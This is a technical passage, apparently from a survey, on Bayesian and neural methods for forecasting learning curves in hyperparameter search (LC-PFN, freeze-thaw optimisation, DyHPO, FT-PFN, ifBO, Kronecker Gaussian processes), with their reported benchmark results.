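Adriaensen and colleagues kept the weighted sum from Domhan's 2015 method but used only three formulas and gave every parameter a definite distribution. Domhan's flat prior has no bounds, so drawing samples from it is impossible in practice.

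| Formula | Value at epoch $t$ | Distribution of the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | $c - a\,t^{-\alpha}$ | $c$ uniform from 0 to 1.25; $a$ uniform from −0.6 to 0.6; $\log\alpha$ normal with mean 0 and variance 4 |
| Janoschek | $c - (c-b)\,e^{-\kappa t^{\delta}}$ | $c$ uniform from 0 to 1; $b$ uniform from 0 to 2; $\log\kappa$ normal with mean −2 and variance 1; $\log\delta$ normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25 |
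| Inverse logarithm | $c - \dfrac{a}{\log(t+1)}$ | $c$ uniform from 0 to 1; $a$ uniform from −0.5 to 0.5 |

The inverse logarithm covers runs that improve very slowly. At epoch 100, the gap to the ceiling is still 15% of its size at epoch 1, and halving it would take about 10,000 epochs. Single components can also fall, because $a$ can be negative and $b$ can be larger than $c$, and this allows the combined curve to dip.

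The three weights are uniform between 0 and 1. The noise variance follows $\log\sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(-8, 2)$, which puts the median noise level at about 1.8 percentage points. The prior excludes any curve that leaves the range from 0 to 1 or ends no higher than it started.

### The network

LC-PFN receives each observed point as an epoch and its value, and each point to be predicted as an epoch alone. Transformers combine information from different inputs through a mechanism called attention, which LC-PFN restricts so that every input draws only on the observed points. Requesting a prediction for epoch 50 therefore doesn't change the prediction for epoch 30. The restriction also means that the network predicts a separate distribution for each epoch rather than a distribution over whole curves, so its output can't show whether the runs that do well at epoch 30 are the same ones that do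 well at epoch 50.

For each epoch it predicts, the network spreads its probability over 1,000 bins. Adriaensen and colleagues chose the bin edges so that a value simulated from the prior is equally likely to fall in any bin, which makes the bins narrow where such values are common. Bins can represent a distribution of almost any shape, including one with two humps, but the forecast can't be more precise than the width of a bin.

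The network handles at most 100 time steps. For longer runs, the group kept only every second point for the 200 epochs of NAS-Bench-201, and every fourteenth for a translation task in PD1 with 1,414.

Log loss needs an extra step because it falls during training and has no upper limit. Adriaensen and colleagues flip it and map it to the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function. The user specifies where useful losses should lie, for example between zero and the loss of the untrained network. The function is nearly straight between those limits, so it barely changes the shape of the curve there, and it compresses values outside them. The inverse function then converts the forecast's median and percentiles back into losses. For PD1, they set the lower limit to the best loss that any run on the task achieved. That loss would be unknown in a real search, but they expect a rough estimate to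 work similarly.

The largest version has 12 layers and 26 million parameters. Training it on 10 million simulated curves took about eight hours with one processor and one graphics card. In that time, the most accurate MCMC setting in the group's comparison could make about 280 forecasts, enough to check five 50-epoch runs after every epoch. The group used the same trained network for all its experiments on real curves.

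### A comparison under the same prior

Adriaensen and colleagues compared the network with MCMC by giving MCMC the same three-formula prior and testing both on 10,000 curves drawn from it. The exact predictive distribution would get the highest expected log-likelihood on these curves, so a higher log-likelihood means a better approximation.

| Method | 10% of curve seen | 20% | 40% | 80% | Seconds per forecast |
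|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC, 2015 settings | 1.63 | 1.94 | 2.27 | 2.47 | 54 |
| MCMC, best settings tried | 1.64 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 2.49 | 103 |
| LC-PFN, 3 layers | 1.65 | 2.04 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 0.006 |
| LC-PFN, 12 layers | 1.76 | 2.13 | 2.40 | 2.52 | 0.05 |

With 10% of the curve visible, the largest network scored 1.76 and the best MCMC setting scored 1.64, so the network typically gave the true values a probability density about 12% higher. The gap in scores was widest with 20% of the curve visible, at 0.17, and shrank to 0.03 at 80%.

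The largest network is about 2,000 times faster than the best MCMC setting. The paper's headline speedup of more than 10,000 times is for the 3-layer network, which is still slightly more accurate than MCMC. All timings are for a single processor without a graphics card.

The amount of simulated data makes a large difference. With 100,000 training curves instead of 10 million, the 12-layer network scored only 1.50 at the 10% mark, clearly below MCMC. With a million it scored 1.70.

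MCMC scores worse here because its chains are too short, and in theory longer chains could match the network. Adriaensen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 curves by collecting up to 100,000 samples per chain, 50 times as many as in 2015. The forecasts kept improving but didn't quite reach the network's score, even at 20,000 times its running time. They estimate that surpassing it would take chains at least ten times longer still, or several hours per forecast. The network's main advantage is therefore its speed, which makes this level of accuracy practical.

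### Forecasts for real curves

To test the methods on real curves, which don't come from the prior, the group took 5,000 from each of the four benchmark collections and ranked LC-PFN, MCMC with the same prior, and the original 2015 method on every curve.

On PD1, LC-PFN ranked above MCMC with the same prior in both log-likelihood and squared error. The same was true on NAS-Bench-201, although MCMC with the original prior beat both methods early in the run.

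On LCBench, LC-PFN and MCMC with the same prior performed about equally well, with LC-PFN slightly behind late in the run. Many LCBench curves are flat, and when a curve stays inside one bin, the network's forecast can't be narrower than that bin, while MCMC's can. Some runs quickly reached almost perfect accuracy, and the network forecast them correctly at first but made large errors once it was given more of the curve. The group thinks the prior doesn't cover such curves well enough.

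On TaskSet, LC-PFN ranked best on 2,500 curves from the top tenth of each task, but MCMC with the same prior did better on another 2,500 from the remaining nine tenths. Many of these lower-ranked curves barely change after scaling, and the group again suspects that the bins explain LC-PFN's weaker result. Poor runs are easy to recognize, so the top curves are the more useful test for someone looking for the best configuration.

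Two later studies by other groups measured how large LC-PFN's errors were. *Architecture-Aware Learning Curve Extrapolation via Graph Ordinary Differential Equation* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods on 200-epoch runs, giving each method the first 10 epochs. On two tabular tasks, LC-PFN had the second-lowest percentage error, and its RMSE over the remaining epochs was 0.053 and 0.056. On NAS-Bench-201 its RMSE was much higher, at 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for CIFAR-100. Another method had an RMSE of about 0.065 on both. It used no information about the architecture, but it was trained on other curves from the same task, while LC-PFN was trained only on simulated ones.

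LC-PFN's errors on CIFAR-10 also grew towards the end of the run. Its RMSE was 0.08 for the forecasts up to epoch 80 and 0.13 for the whole period up to epoch 200. The competing method's error fell slightly over the same span, so the late part of these curves isn't inherently harder to predict.

Li and Zhao, in *Difficulty-Aware Learning Curve Extrapolation*, found an average percentage error of 24.4% for LC-PFN across the four collections, from 10.1% on LCBench to 38.5% on PD1. They then gave a similar network three extra numbers calculated from the partial curve: its average gain per epoch, its deviation from a straight line and its jumpiness. The error fell to 19.3% without any change to the formula-based prior. An exact Bayesian predictor would gain nothing from these numbers, because the observed points already contain this information. The improvement suggests that LC-PFN doesn't use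 all the information in the observed points.

### Stopping runs with LC-PFN

Adriaensen and colleagues tested the forecasts' practical value on 53 tasks: 35 from LCBench, 12 from TaskSet and 3 each from PD1 and NAS-Bench-201. Each simulated search went through a task's recorded runs in a fixed random order and had enough epochs for 20 full runs. Stopping a run freed its remaining epochs for the next one, and a stopped run could not resume. The group repeated this with 40 different orders per task, for a total of 2,120 searches per method.

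The rule kept the 5% threshold from 2015 and let a run continue if its chance of beating the best result so far was above that threshold at any remaining epoch. One version checked after each epoch, starting with the second, and another checked only at 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the run. The group compared both with searches that never stopped a run early and with "patience" rules, the traditional form of early stopping.

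| Collection | Tasks | Checking after every epoch, compared with never stopping |
|---|---|---|
| LCBench | 35 | 2 to 6 times faster on 30 tasks, 1 to 2 times on 5 |
| TaskSet | 12 | 2 to 6 times faster on all |
| PD1 | 3 | 2 to 6 times faster on all |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 3 | Slower on all |

Here, "faster" means that the search needed fewer epochs to match the final regret of a search without stopping. The speedup averaged about 3.3-fold on LCBench and TaskSet. Some patience rules did even better on some of the 35 LCBench tasks but failed on others, whereas LC-PFN was not significantly slower on any of the 35.

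Checking after every epoch worked better on average than checking four times, even though it gives the rule more chances to stop a good run by mistake. The network made all the forecasts for an entire search in at most about a minute. MCMC takes 54 seconds per forecast, so checking this often with it would take hours. The network's speed therefore improves the search by making frequent checks practical.

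The rule requires two observations because a forecast based on too little data mostly reflects the prior. On an easy task, where many runs end near 100% accuracy, the prior gives almost any new run less than a 5% chance of beating the record, so the rule could reject runs before they had started. Checking after one epoch reduced performance on LCBench, which contains some very easy tasks.

### Why it failed on NAS-Bench-201

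The curves in NAS-Bench-201 have an inflection point, where a curve starts bending the other way. Accuracy rises quickly, seems to level off, and then climbs faster again late in the run. In *LC-PFN*, a blog post about their method, Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues explain that most of these curves are very unlikely under the prior. They blame the prior for the failure, not the network.

About half of the prior's Janoschek components are S-shaped, but their inflection points mark a change from speeding up to slowing down, usually within the first few epochs. When a NAS-Bench-201 run reaches its plateau, the simulated curves that match it best stay nearly flat, so the forecast misses the late climb. The stopping rule makes this worse because it compares these forecasts with a record set by the first run, which trains to the end and so includes its own late climb. The rule can easily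 stop runs that would have set a new record.

The patience rules failed on the same three tasks, as one would expect if the runs pause before improving again. With a more cautious threshold, which stopped runs only if their chance of success was below 0.1%, the slowdown on NAS-Bench-201 almost disappeared, but the savings on the other tasks mostly shrank to twofold or less.

### One curve at a time

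LC-PFN uses only the partial curve of the run it is forecasting. Two runs with the same first ten epochs get the same forecast, even if one uses a learning rate that has already failed in a dozen other runs. The forecasts also don't improve as a search goes on. FT-PFN, a successor, takes in the hyperparameters and partial curves of several runs at once.

Like a formula fitted to a single run, the network can be used from the first run of a search. But it ignores earlier runs even when they are available, which makes its forecasts worse than they could be. On LCBench, the prior that *Empirical Gaussian Processes* estimates from past curves gave clearly better forecasts than LC-PFN.

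The other limit is the range of curve shapes in the prior. Adriaensen and colleagues list several that their prior lacks, including runs that diverge, runs that start slowly, and "double descent", in which performance gets worse for a while before improving again. Their simulated curves also have equally strong noise at every epoch. Later priors cover more of these cases, and the one from Fredsgaard and colleagues includes divergence and occasional large outliers. But every change to the prior requires retraining the network, while MCMC can use a new prior immediately.

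A PFN can also be trained on recorded curves instead of simulated ones. *Tune My Adam, Please!* (2025) describes a PFN trained on real TaskSet curves, with random distortions of the accuracy or loss scale to add variety. Training without such precautions risks overfitting. *Context-Aware Learning Curve Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* reports that LC-PFN often overfits when trained directly on real curves, which in that paper show performance against data-set size.

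## Bayesian models that learn from several hyperparameter settings at once

Two configurations that differ only slightly, such as learning rates of 0.010 and 0.011, usually produce similar learning curves. Curve formulas and LC-PFN don't use this similarity. A joint model has one prior for the curves of all configurations, so a measurement from one run changes the forecasts for the others. This helps most before a run has started or in its first few epochs, when it has few or no measurements of its own.

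Suppose that, before a search begins, the final accuracy of any configuration has a normal distribution with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each configuration then has a 16% chance of beating a target of 0.85. Now one run finishes at 0.75. For a second, untrained configuration whose final accuracy has a correlation of $\rho$ with the first, the updated distribution has

$$\text{mean} = 0.80 + \rho\,(0.75 - 0.80), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = 0.05\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

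If the two configurations are close neighbours and $\rho$ is 0.8, the forecast is 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the chance of beating 0.85 drops to about 0.1%. A search could skip the close neighbour without training it at all. If the configurations have less in common and $\rho$ is 0.3, the chance is still 9%.

A Gaussian process does this calculation for any number of runs. Its covariance function gives a correlation for every pair of configurations, high for similar settings and low for very different ones. The software uses the results so far to estimate how quickly the correlation falls as each hyperparameter changes.

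*Model-Based Asynchronous Successive Halving*, a guide to the Syne Tune tuning library, shows the benefit of a joint model by comparing two search methods that stop runs in the same way. ASHA, a parallel version of successive halving, picks new configurations at random, while MOBSTER picks them using a joint Gaussian process over configurations and epochs. On an image task from NAS-Bench-201, with eight workers and eight hours, ASHA started poor configurations at a constant rate. It stopped them after one epoch, but those epochs added up. MOBSTER soon avoided the worst configurations and outperformed ASHA after about five hours. On an easier task with four workers and three hours, the two did about equally well, so the model needs some time before it helps.

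### Freeze-thaw optimization

Bayesian optimization fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. It traditionally trains every configuration to the end. In *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2014) proposed a version that can pause ("freeze") a run after any epoch, work on others, and resume ("thaw") it later.

Their model assumes that a run's loss decays roughly exponentially towards an unknown final value. Nobody knows the rate of decay $\lambda$ in advance, so the covariance function averages over all possible rates, weighted by a gamma distribution $\psi$ with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

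$$k(t,t') = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda t'}\,\psi(\lambda)\,d\lambda = \left(\frac{\beta}{t+t'+\beta}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

This is the covariance between the curve's distances from its final value at epochs $t$ and $t'$. Setting $t'$ equal to $t$ gives the variance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the standard deviation falls from 1 at the start to 0.45 at epoch 1, 0.16 at epoch 10 and 0.05 at epoch 100. Curves from this prior therefore change a lot early and then settle. The spread shrinks as a power of $t$, more slowly than any single exponential, because the average includes very slow decays.

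The joint model has two levels. One Gaussian process covers the final losses of all configurations, so similar configurations have similar final losses. Each curve also has its own Gaussian process, with the covariance function above, which describes how the curve approaches its final loss. The curves are independent of each other given the final losses, so other runs can help predict a run's final loss but not how its curve approaches that loss.

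This simplification makes the two-level model much faster than a Gaussian process over all the measurements. With $N$ configurations and $T$ epochs each, the computation time is proportional to $N^3 + T^3 + NT^2$ instead of $N^3T^3$. For 100 runs of 50 epochs, that is about 90,000 times faster, ignoring constant factors.

The forecast weights each source of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. In the example, the prediction for the second configuration based on the neighbouring run was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Suppose the second configuration starts training, and its first few epochs alone give a prediction of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The combined forecast is 0.77, still close to the prediction from the neighbouring run. If the curve still gives a prediction of 0.82 later in training, but with a standard deviation of 0.01, the combined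 forecast rises to 0.81.

### Resuming an old run or starting a new one

After every epoch, the search has to decide what to train next. Swersky and colleagues first make a shortlist of ten partly trained runs and three new configurations. They choose the candidates with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting failures as zero. Expected improvement can't make the final choice, however, because it would always favour new configurations over the partly trained ones. The search instead looks for the epoch of training that would reveal most about which candidate is best:

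1. Use the model to estimate each candidate's probability of having the lowest final loss.
2. For each candidate, simulate its next measurement several times, and recalculate these probabilities as if each simulated value had occurred.
3. Train the candidate whose simulated measurements reduce the uncertainty about the winner the most, on average. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when one candidate is certain to win and highest when all are equally likely.

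The search trains that candidate for one epoch, updates the model and makes a new shortlist. It needs no stopping threshold because it never ends a run permanently. Pausing a promising run by mistake does little harm if later evidence leads the search to resume it. However, the search has to store the weights of every paused model.

Swersky and colleagues tested freeze-thaw on three problems: logistic regression on handwritten digits, a topic model of 250,000 Wikipedia documents, and a model that predicts film ratings. They compared it with standard Bayesian optimization, which treated the number of epochs as one more hyperparameter. Across five searches per problem, freeze-thaw on average reached low losses in far fewer epochs on all three, with the largest gain on the topic model. On the film ratings, it began by training many configurations for a few epochs each, and later often returned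 to promising runs for a few epochs at a time. The results count only training epochs, not the time spent on the Gaussian process.

None of the three problems involved a deep network, and later studies questioned whether exponential decay suits deep networks' learning curves. Klein, Falkner and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Curve Prediction with Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a Gaussian process with the freeze-thaw covariance function to single curves, including those of small image classifiers. The model's average forecasts were competitive, but it was overconfident, especially when little of the curve was available. They suspect that the exponential assumption is too rigid. Nguyen, Schulze and Osborne (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning*, worked with deep reinforcement learning, where performance fluctuates widely and doesn't follow an exponential. When they used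 the freeze-thaw covariance function in a joint model, the search did worse than their own method, which condenses each curve into a single score.

Both studies tested only the method's covariance function. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't run the full method because its code was unavailable, and Klein's group left out the sharing of information between configurations. Their results are therefore evidence against the assumed curve shape, but they don't show how well pausing and resuming training works for deep networks.

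### A neural network that predicts curve parameters

Klein and colleagues also used a joint model, but replaced the Gaussian process with a Bayesian neural network. This kind of network has a probability distribution over its weights, rather than the single value per weight of an ordinary network, so it gives a range of forecasts instead of one.

The network takes a configuration as input. Its "learning-curve layer" then builds the forecast from five of the formulas that Domhan and colleagues had used:

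$$\hat{y}(x,t) = \hat{y}_\infty(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k(x)\,\varphi_k\bigl(t \mid \theta_k(x)\bigr).$$

For each configuration $x$, the network predicts the final value $\hat{y}_\infty$, the weight $w_k$ and parameters $\theta_k$ of each formula $\varphi_k$, and the noise level. Because the same network learns from the curves of all runs, it can predict a full curve for a configuration that nobody has trained.

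Klein's group trained 40 configurations of a fully connected network ten times each, changing only the random seed. The variation between repeats differed by orders of magnitude across configurations and was related to final performance, so they let the noise level in their model vary between configurations.

They then tested the network on four collections of recorded curves: 256 convolutional image classifiers, 4,096 fully connected networks, and 1,024 each of logistic regression models and variational autoencoders (networks that learn to generate data). On image classifier configurations it had not trained on, the network's mean squared error was 0.007, so its predictions were typically off by about 8 percentage points. The learning-curve layer mostly improved the estimates of uncertainty. On the fully connected networks, it raised the average log-likelihood from 0.50 to 0.80, while the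 squared error stayed at about 0.02. On the autoencoders, it halved the squared error, but the log-likelihood fell from 2.34 to 1.39.

When part of the curve was visible, the network predicted better than Domhan's single-curve method early in the run. For almost complete curves, single-curve methods were clearly better, and if only a single number was needed, the last observed value was hard to beat. One reason may be that the network doesn't take the partial curve as an input. The curve's measurements can affect a forecast only by changing the network's weights, which all the curves share.

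This is also why the model is slow to update during a search. Each new measurement changes the probability distribution over thousands of weights, and the only practical way to find the new distribution is to run MCMC again. Klein's group avoided rerunning it after every epoch by using the network only to choose new configurations for Hyperband, which repeats successive halving with different numbers of configurations and starting budgets. Hyperband normally chooses configurations at random. Their version drew many random configurations and kept those with the best predicted final accuracy. In a simulated search over the image classifiers, it approached the best configuration faster than either plain Hyperband or standard Bayesian optimization, even counting the time spent on the model. With logistic regression, it beat Hyperband but not Bayesian optimization.

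### DyHPO: forecasting one step ahead

*Supervising the Multi-Fidelity Race of Hyperparameter Configurations* (Wistuba, Kadra and Grabocka, 2022) returned to Gaussian processes with DyHPO, a method that uses a neural network to determine which runs are similar. The network combines a run's hyperparameters, epoch number and partial curve into a short list of numbers. The covariance function compares these lists, so two runs with different settings can still count as similar if their curves look alike. DyHPO trains the network and the Gaussian process together on the search's own results and updates both after every step.

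DyHPO predicts only the next epoch. For a run that has completed $j-1$ epochs, it calculates

$$\mathrm{EI}(x,j) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{y_j(x) - y_j^{\max},\,0\}\bigr],$$

where $y_j^{\max}$ is the best accuracy of any run at epoch $j$, or at any epoch if no run has got that far. The search trains the run with the highest value for one more epoch and repeats the calculation. A run entering its eleventh epoch therefore competes with the best accuracy at epoch 11, rather than with the final accuracy of an older run. This is fairer to young runs, but a late bloomer gets no credit for improvements that are more than one epoch away.

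Wistuba and colleagues compared DyHPO with seven other methods on 50 tasks from LCBench, TaskSet and NAS-Bench-201. On LCBench, its lead was statistically significant halfway through the search and at the end. On TaskSet, it also led clearly at the halfway point, but by the end its lead over BOHB, a version of Hyperband with model-based sampling, had narrowed. Removing the partial curves from DyHPO's inputs noticeably worsened its results on the largest NAS-Bench-201 task.

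DyHPO looks only one step ahead, but it still found runs that started poorly and did well later. On NAS-Bench-201, up to 80% of the runs in the top third at a given epoch had been outside the top third at an earlier epoch. Among the runs that DyHPO chose to continue, the share was above 80%. These ranks are relative to each method's own selection of runs, so the comparison is rough.

Updating DyHPO's model takes time, so Wistuba and colleagues recommend random search when training is very fast. For tasks with epochs of at least ten seconds, DyHPO kept its lead even when they counted the update time.

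### FT-PFN: many partial curves in one forward pass

*In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues, 2024) removed the updating. Its model, FT-PFN, is a prior-data fitted network like LC-PFN, but it trains on simulated sets of related curves instead of single curves.

Each simulated set of curves represents one tuning task. For each set, the simulation creates a small, untrained neural network with random weights. This network turns any choice of hyperparameters into 22 numbers that describe a curve: its final value, its noise level, and the weights and parameters of four formulas. Similar hyperparameters tend to give similar numbers, and so similar curves. Because every set has a new random network, the hyperparameters that matter and their effects differ between sets. All curves in a set start at the same performance,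 as they would if every run began with an untrained model.

FT-PFN resembles the model from Klein's group, in which a neural network also predicts the parameters of curve formulas. But Klein's group had to fit their network to the task at hand with MCMC, which FT-PFN doesn't need. FT-PFN's four formulas cover nine of Domhan's eleven. They also allow a breaking point after which a curve can stall or get worse, so the prior includes runs that diverge.

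During a search, FT-PFN takes as input every measurement so far, each with its hyperparameters and epoch number, and predicts the performance of any configuration at any epoch. Each new measurement becomes another input, and the model's weights do not change.

Rakotoarison and colleagues compared FT-PFN with DyHPO and with DPL, a group of five neural networks that predict power-law curves from the hyperparameters. They also trained a version that received the partial curves of all runs but not their hyperparameters. The table gives the median results across tasks when 1,000 measurements were available.

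| Model | LCBench: log-likelihood | LCBench: squared error | PD1: log-likelihood | PD1: squared error | Seconds to fit and predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | −11.98 | 0.007 | −11.02 | 0.035 | 42 |
| DyHPO | −0.37 | 0.012 | −0.46 | 0.071 | 60 |
| FT-PFN without hyperparameters | 1.76 | 0.007 | 1.12 | 0.024 | 0.7 |
| FT-PFN | 2.12 | 0.004 | 1.13 | 0.024 | 0.7 |

DPL's errors were fairly small on LCBench, but its very low log-likelihood shows that it was far too confident. DyHPO did poorly because it isn't built to forecast many epochs ahead, as the test required. On TaskSet, DPL matched FT-PFN's squared error of 0.004, but its log-likelihood was again extremely low.

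Comparison with the version without hyperparameters shows most directly how much similarity between configurations helps prediction. On LCBench, adding the hyperparameters cut the squared error from 0.007 to 0.004. On PD1, they made no difference with 1,000 measurements and slightly increased the error with 400 or 1,800. Knowing which configurations are similar therefore helps only on some kinds of task, possibly because the simulated link between hyperparameters and curves matches LCBench better than PD1.

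FT-PFN was 10 to 100 times faster than DPL and DyHPO, depending on the number of measurements. With 1,800 measurements, it took 1.7 seconds on one processor, while DPL took 73 seconds and DyHPO took 166. These delays add up because a freeze-thaw search needs a new forecast after every training step.

### ifBO: choosing which run to advance

A forecast still has to become a decision, and here the question is which run to train next. Rakotoarison and colleagues combine FT-PFN with a new selection rule in a search method called ifBO. The rule chooses the configuration with the highest probability of exceeding a target $T$ within the next $h$ steps:

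$$P\bigl(y_{\min(b+h,\,m)} > T\bigr), \qquad T = y_{\text{best}} + \tau\,(1-y_{\text{best}}),$$

where $b$ is the number of steps the run has completed and $m$ is the maximum length of a run. A small $h$ favours runs that are about to improve, while a large one gives new or slow runs a chance. Similarly, a low target favours small but likely improvements, and a high target favours riskier runs that could improve a lot.

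No single setting is best throughout a search, so ifBO draws new random values of $h$ and $\tau$ each time it chooses a configuration to train for one step. The number of steps $h$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to $m$, and $\tau$ lies between 0.0001 and 0.1, with small values more common. If the best accuracy so far is 0.90, the target can be anywhere from 0.90001 to 0.91.

The experiments gave each method 1,000 training steps per task, enough for 20 full runs on LCBench and TaskSet, and repeated every search ten times. ifBO had the lowest regret on LCBench and TaskSet, came close to the best method on PD1, and had the best average rank on all three. With this small budget, the freeze-thaw methods as a group did better than Hyperband, ASHA and random search, none of which forecasts learning curves.

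The selection rule mattered at least as much as the accuracy of the forecasts. When Rakotoarison and colleagues replaced it with expected improvement at the end of the run, searches using the same FT-PFN forecasts did very poorly on LCBench and PD1. Expected improvement one step ahead failed on PD1 and TaskSet. Yet DPL and DyHPO used these two rules successfully on some of the collections. The group suspects that the cause is FT-PFN's more realistic uncertainty. A configuration's expected improvement can be high if the forecast gives even a small probability to a very good result. The search then keeps trying the configurations it has the least information about, and runs out of budget before it has trained any of them properly. DPL may have avoided this problem because its forecasts are overconfident.

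FT-PFN accepts at most ten hyperparameters, and the user has to scale them and the performance measure to between 0 and 1. Rakotoarison and colleagues concede that ifBO needs too many runs for tasks such as training large language models.

ifBO spends a fixed budget, and someone has to decide how large it should be. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) treats this as part of the search by charging a cost $\lambda$ for every training step and maximizing the best score minus the total cost. Under its model, a stopping rule based on expected improvement trains for at most $1/\lambda$ further steps on average. At a cost of 0.001 per step, that is 1,000 steps. On recorded curves, more elaborate rules gained most when training was cheap, except on LCBench, and little when it was expensive.

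### Gaussian processes with latent Kronecker structure

Swersky and colleagues had suggested an alternative for curves that don't decay exponentially: a joint Gaussian process with one covariance function for the hyperparameters and another for time, multiplied together. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Gaussian Processes for Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Structure*, made this practical for large collections of partial curves. The covariance between two measurements is

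$$k\bigl((x,t),(x',t')\bigr) = k_1(x,x')\,k_2(t,t').$$

Two measurements are strongly related if both their configurations and their epochs are similar. Unlike in the freeze-thaw model, similar configurations share the whole shape of their curves as well as their final values.

The covariance matrix is hard to handle because it has one row and one column for every measurement. An LCBench task with 2,000 configurations and 52 recorded steps has 104,000 measurements, so the matrix has almost 11 billion entries and takes up about 87 gigabytes. If every run is complete, however, the matrix is the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one comparing the configurations and the other comparing the steps. This means that it consists of copies of one smaller matrix, each multiplied by an entry of the other. The software can work with the two smaller matrices, which have about 4 million entries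 in total, without writing out the large one.

Runs that stop early leave gaps in the grid of configurations and steps, and the matrix of the remaining measurements is no longer a Kronecker product. But it is still part of one, namely the matrix that would exist if all the runs were complete:

$$K_{\text{observed}} = P\,(K_1 \otimes K_2)\,P^{\top},$$

where $P$ removes the rows that belong to missing measurements. To multiply this matrix by a list of numbers, the software fills the gaps with zeros, multiplies by the two small matrices in turn, and discards the results for the missing entries. An iterative solver can compute the forecast from such multiplications alone. The zeros are only a device for the calculation and don't count as data, so the model remains the same.

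Because the method works on the full grid, it saves less time and memory when more of the grid is empty. In *Scalable Gaussian Processes with Latent Kronecker Structure*, Lin, Ament and colleagues (2025) calculate that with $p$ configurations and $q$ steps, the method stops saving time when the empty share of the grid reaches $1-\sqrt{1/p+1/q}$, which is 86% for LCBench. A search that abandons most runs within the first seven of 52 epochs would be near that limit. The method would still save memory until 98% of the grid was empty.

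In the 2024 tests, fitting the model to a grid of 512 configurations by 512 steps took about six seconds. The standard calculation took over three and a half minutes on a 128-by-128 grid and ran out of memory at 256 by 256.

Lin's group also repeated the LCBench forecasting test from the FT-PFN study. Their model's squared error was similar to or lower than FT-PFN's, but its log-likelihood was slightly worse. Their model has 10 adjustable parameters and no built-in knowledge of what learning curves look like, while FT-PFN has 14.69 million parameters and was trained on millions of simulated curves. On LCBench at least, the other runs in the search evidently provide much of the information that FT-PFN gets from simulated curves.

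The 2025 study compared the exact model with three approximate Gaussian processes on all 35 LCBench tasks. A tenth of the curves were complete, and the rest stopped at random epochs. On average, the exact model had the best log-likelihood and took the least time. On seven of the tasks, it needed between 0.4 and 2.4 minutes, while the next fastest method took about 6.5. But two of the approximations had smaller errors on average. On a particle-physics task, the exact model's error was 38% higher than that of the best approximation. Lin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the visible measurements come mostly from early epochs and the missing ones mostly from late epochs.

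These two studies tested forecasts but did not use them to run a search. The model also assumes the same noise level for every configuration, although Klein's group had found noise levels that differed by orders of magnitude. Lin and colleagues suggest letting the noise level vary and using covariance functions designed for learning curves, neither of which would lose the computational savings.

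## Predicting from the curves of earlier runs

The joint models share evidence between runs, but each starts from a prior over curves. A trend-based method relies on finished runs instead. If performance in those runs jumped late in training, the forecast can include a late jump, even if no standard formula has that shape.

### Matching a finished run

An invented example shows the simplest version. An earlier run had accuracies of 0.50 and 0.60 at its first two checks and finished at 0.70. A new run has 0.45 and 0.57 at the same two checks. It gained 0.12 between them, which is 1.2 times the earlier run's gain of 0.10. Stretching the old curve by 1.2 and lowering it by 0.15 makes it pass through both new points:

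$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}}(t) = 1.2\,y_{\text{old}}(t) - 0.15.$$

This gives a forecast of 0.69 at the horizon. The transformation changes only the height of the curve, so every bend in the forecast falls at the same epoch as in the old run.

Two points aren't enough to choose between earlier runs, because almost any curve can be stretched and shifted to pass through them. Suppose a second finished run went from 0.40 to 0.60 and ended at 0.66. Multiplying its values by 0.6 and adding 0.21 also fits the new run's two points exactly, but gives a forecast of 0.61. A third measurement helps to choose between the two earlier runs. If they had reached 0.65 and 0.64 by then, the first match predicts 0.63 for the new run and the second predicts 0.59. A new run that reaches 0.63 looks more like the first. Since measurements are noisy, it is safer to average several good matches than to trust the best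 one.

### Forecasts from "previous builds"

Chandrashekaran and Lane (2017), in *Speeding up Hyper-Parameter Optimization by Extrapolation of Learning Curves Using Previous Builds*, used this kind of matching to stop runs early. A "build", as Schmidt, Gastinger and colleagues explain in *HAMLET* (2020), is a training run with one particular configuration. The previous builds all come from the same data set as the current run. For each previous build $i$, the method finds the scale $a_i$ and shift $b_i$ that minimize

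$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(y_t - a_i\,y_t^{(i)} - b_i\bigr)^2,$$

and then averages the forecasts of the builds that fit best. This is ordinary straight-line regression, with the old curve on one axis and the new one on the other, so it has an exact solution.

The old curves never match perfectly, so the method adds a noise term to the transformed curves. According to Mohr and van Rijn, it measures uncertainty by the variance among the selected curves. If they end far apart, the forecast is uncertain. Throughout training, the method checks whether the run still has a good enough chance of beating the best one so far, and stops it if not.

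Chandrashekaran and Lane reported better results than Domhan's weighted sum of formulas. Wistuba and Pedapati (2020) later confirmed this in their own comparison in *Learning to Rank Learning Curves*. Wistuba and Pedapati point out that Domhan's method works on the very first run but needs to see more epochs, while matching needs a few earlier curves and can then forecast after only a few epochs.

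### Forecasting as ordinary regression

Matching ignores everything about a run except its curve. Baker, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search Using Performance Prediction*, treated each finished run as one example in a regression problem, which let them add other information. The output is the final validation accuracy. The inputs are:

- the accuracies so far, the changes from one epoch to the next, and the changes in those changes
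- the number of layers and the total number of weights
- the training hyperparameters, such as the initial learning rate

They trained a separate regression model for each length of partial curve, so runs at epoch 10 and epoch 11 go to different models. They mainly used support vector regression, which tolerates small errors and, in its nonlinear form, predicts from a run's similarity to the training examples. Ordinary linear regression and random forests (averages of many decision trees) did nearly as well.

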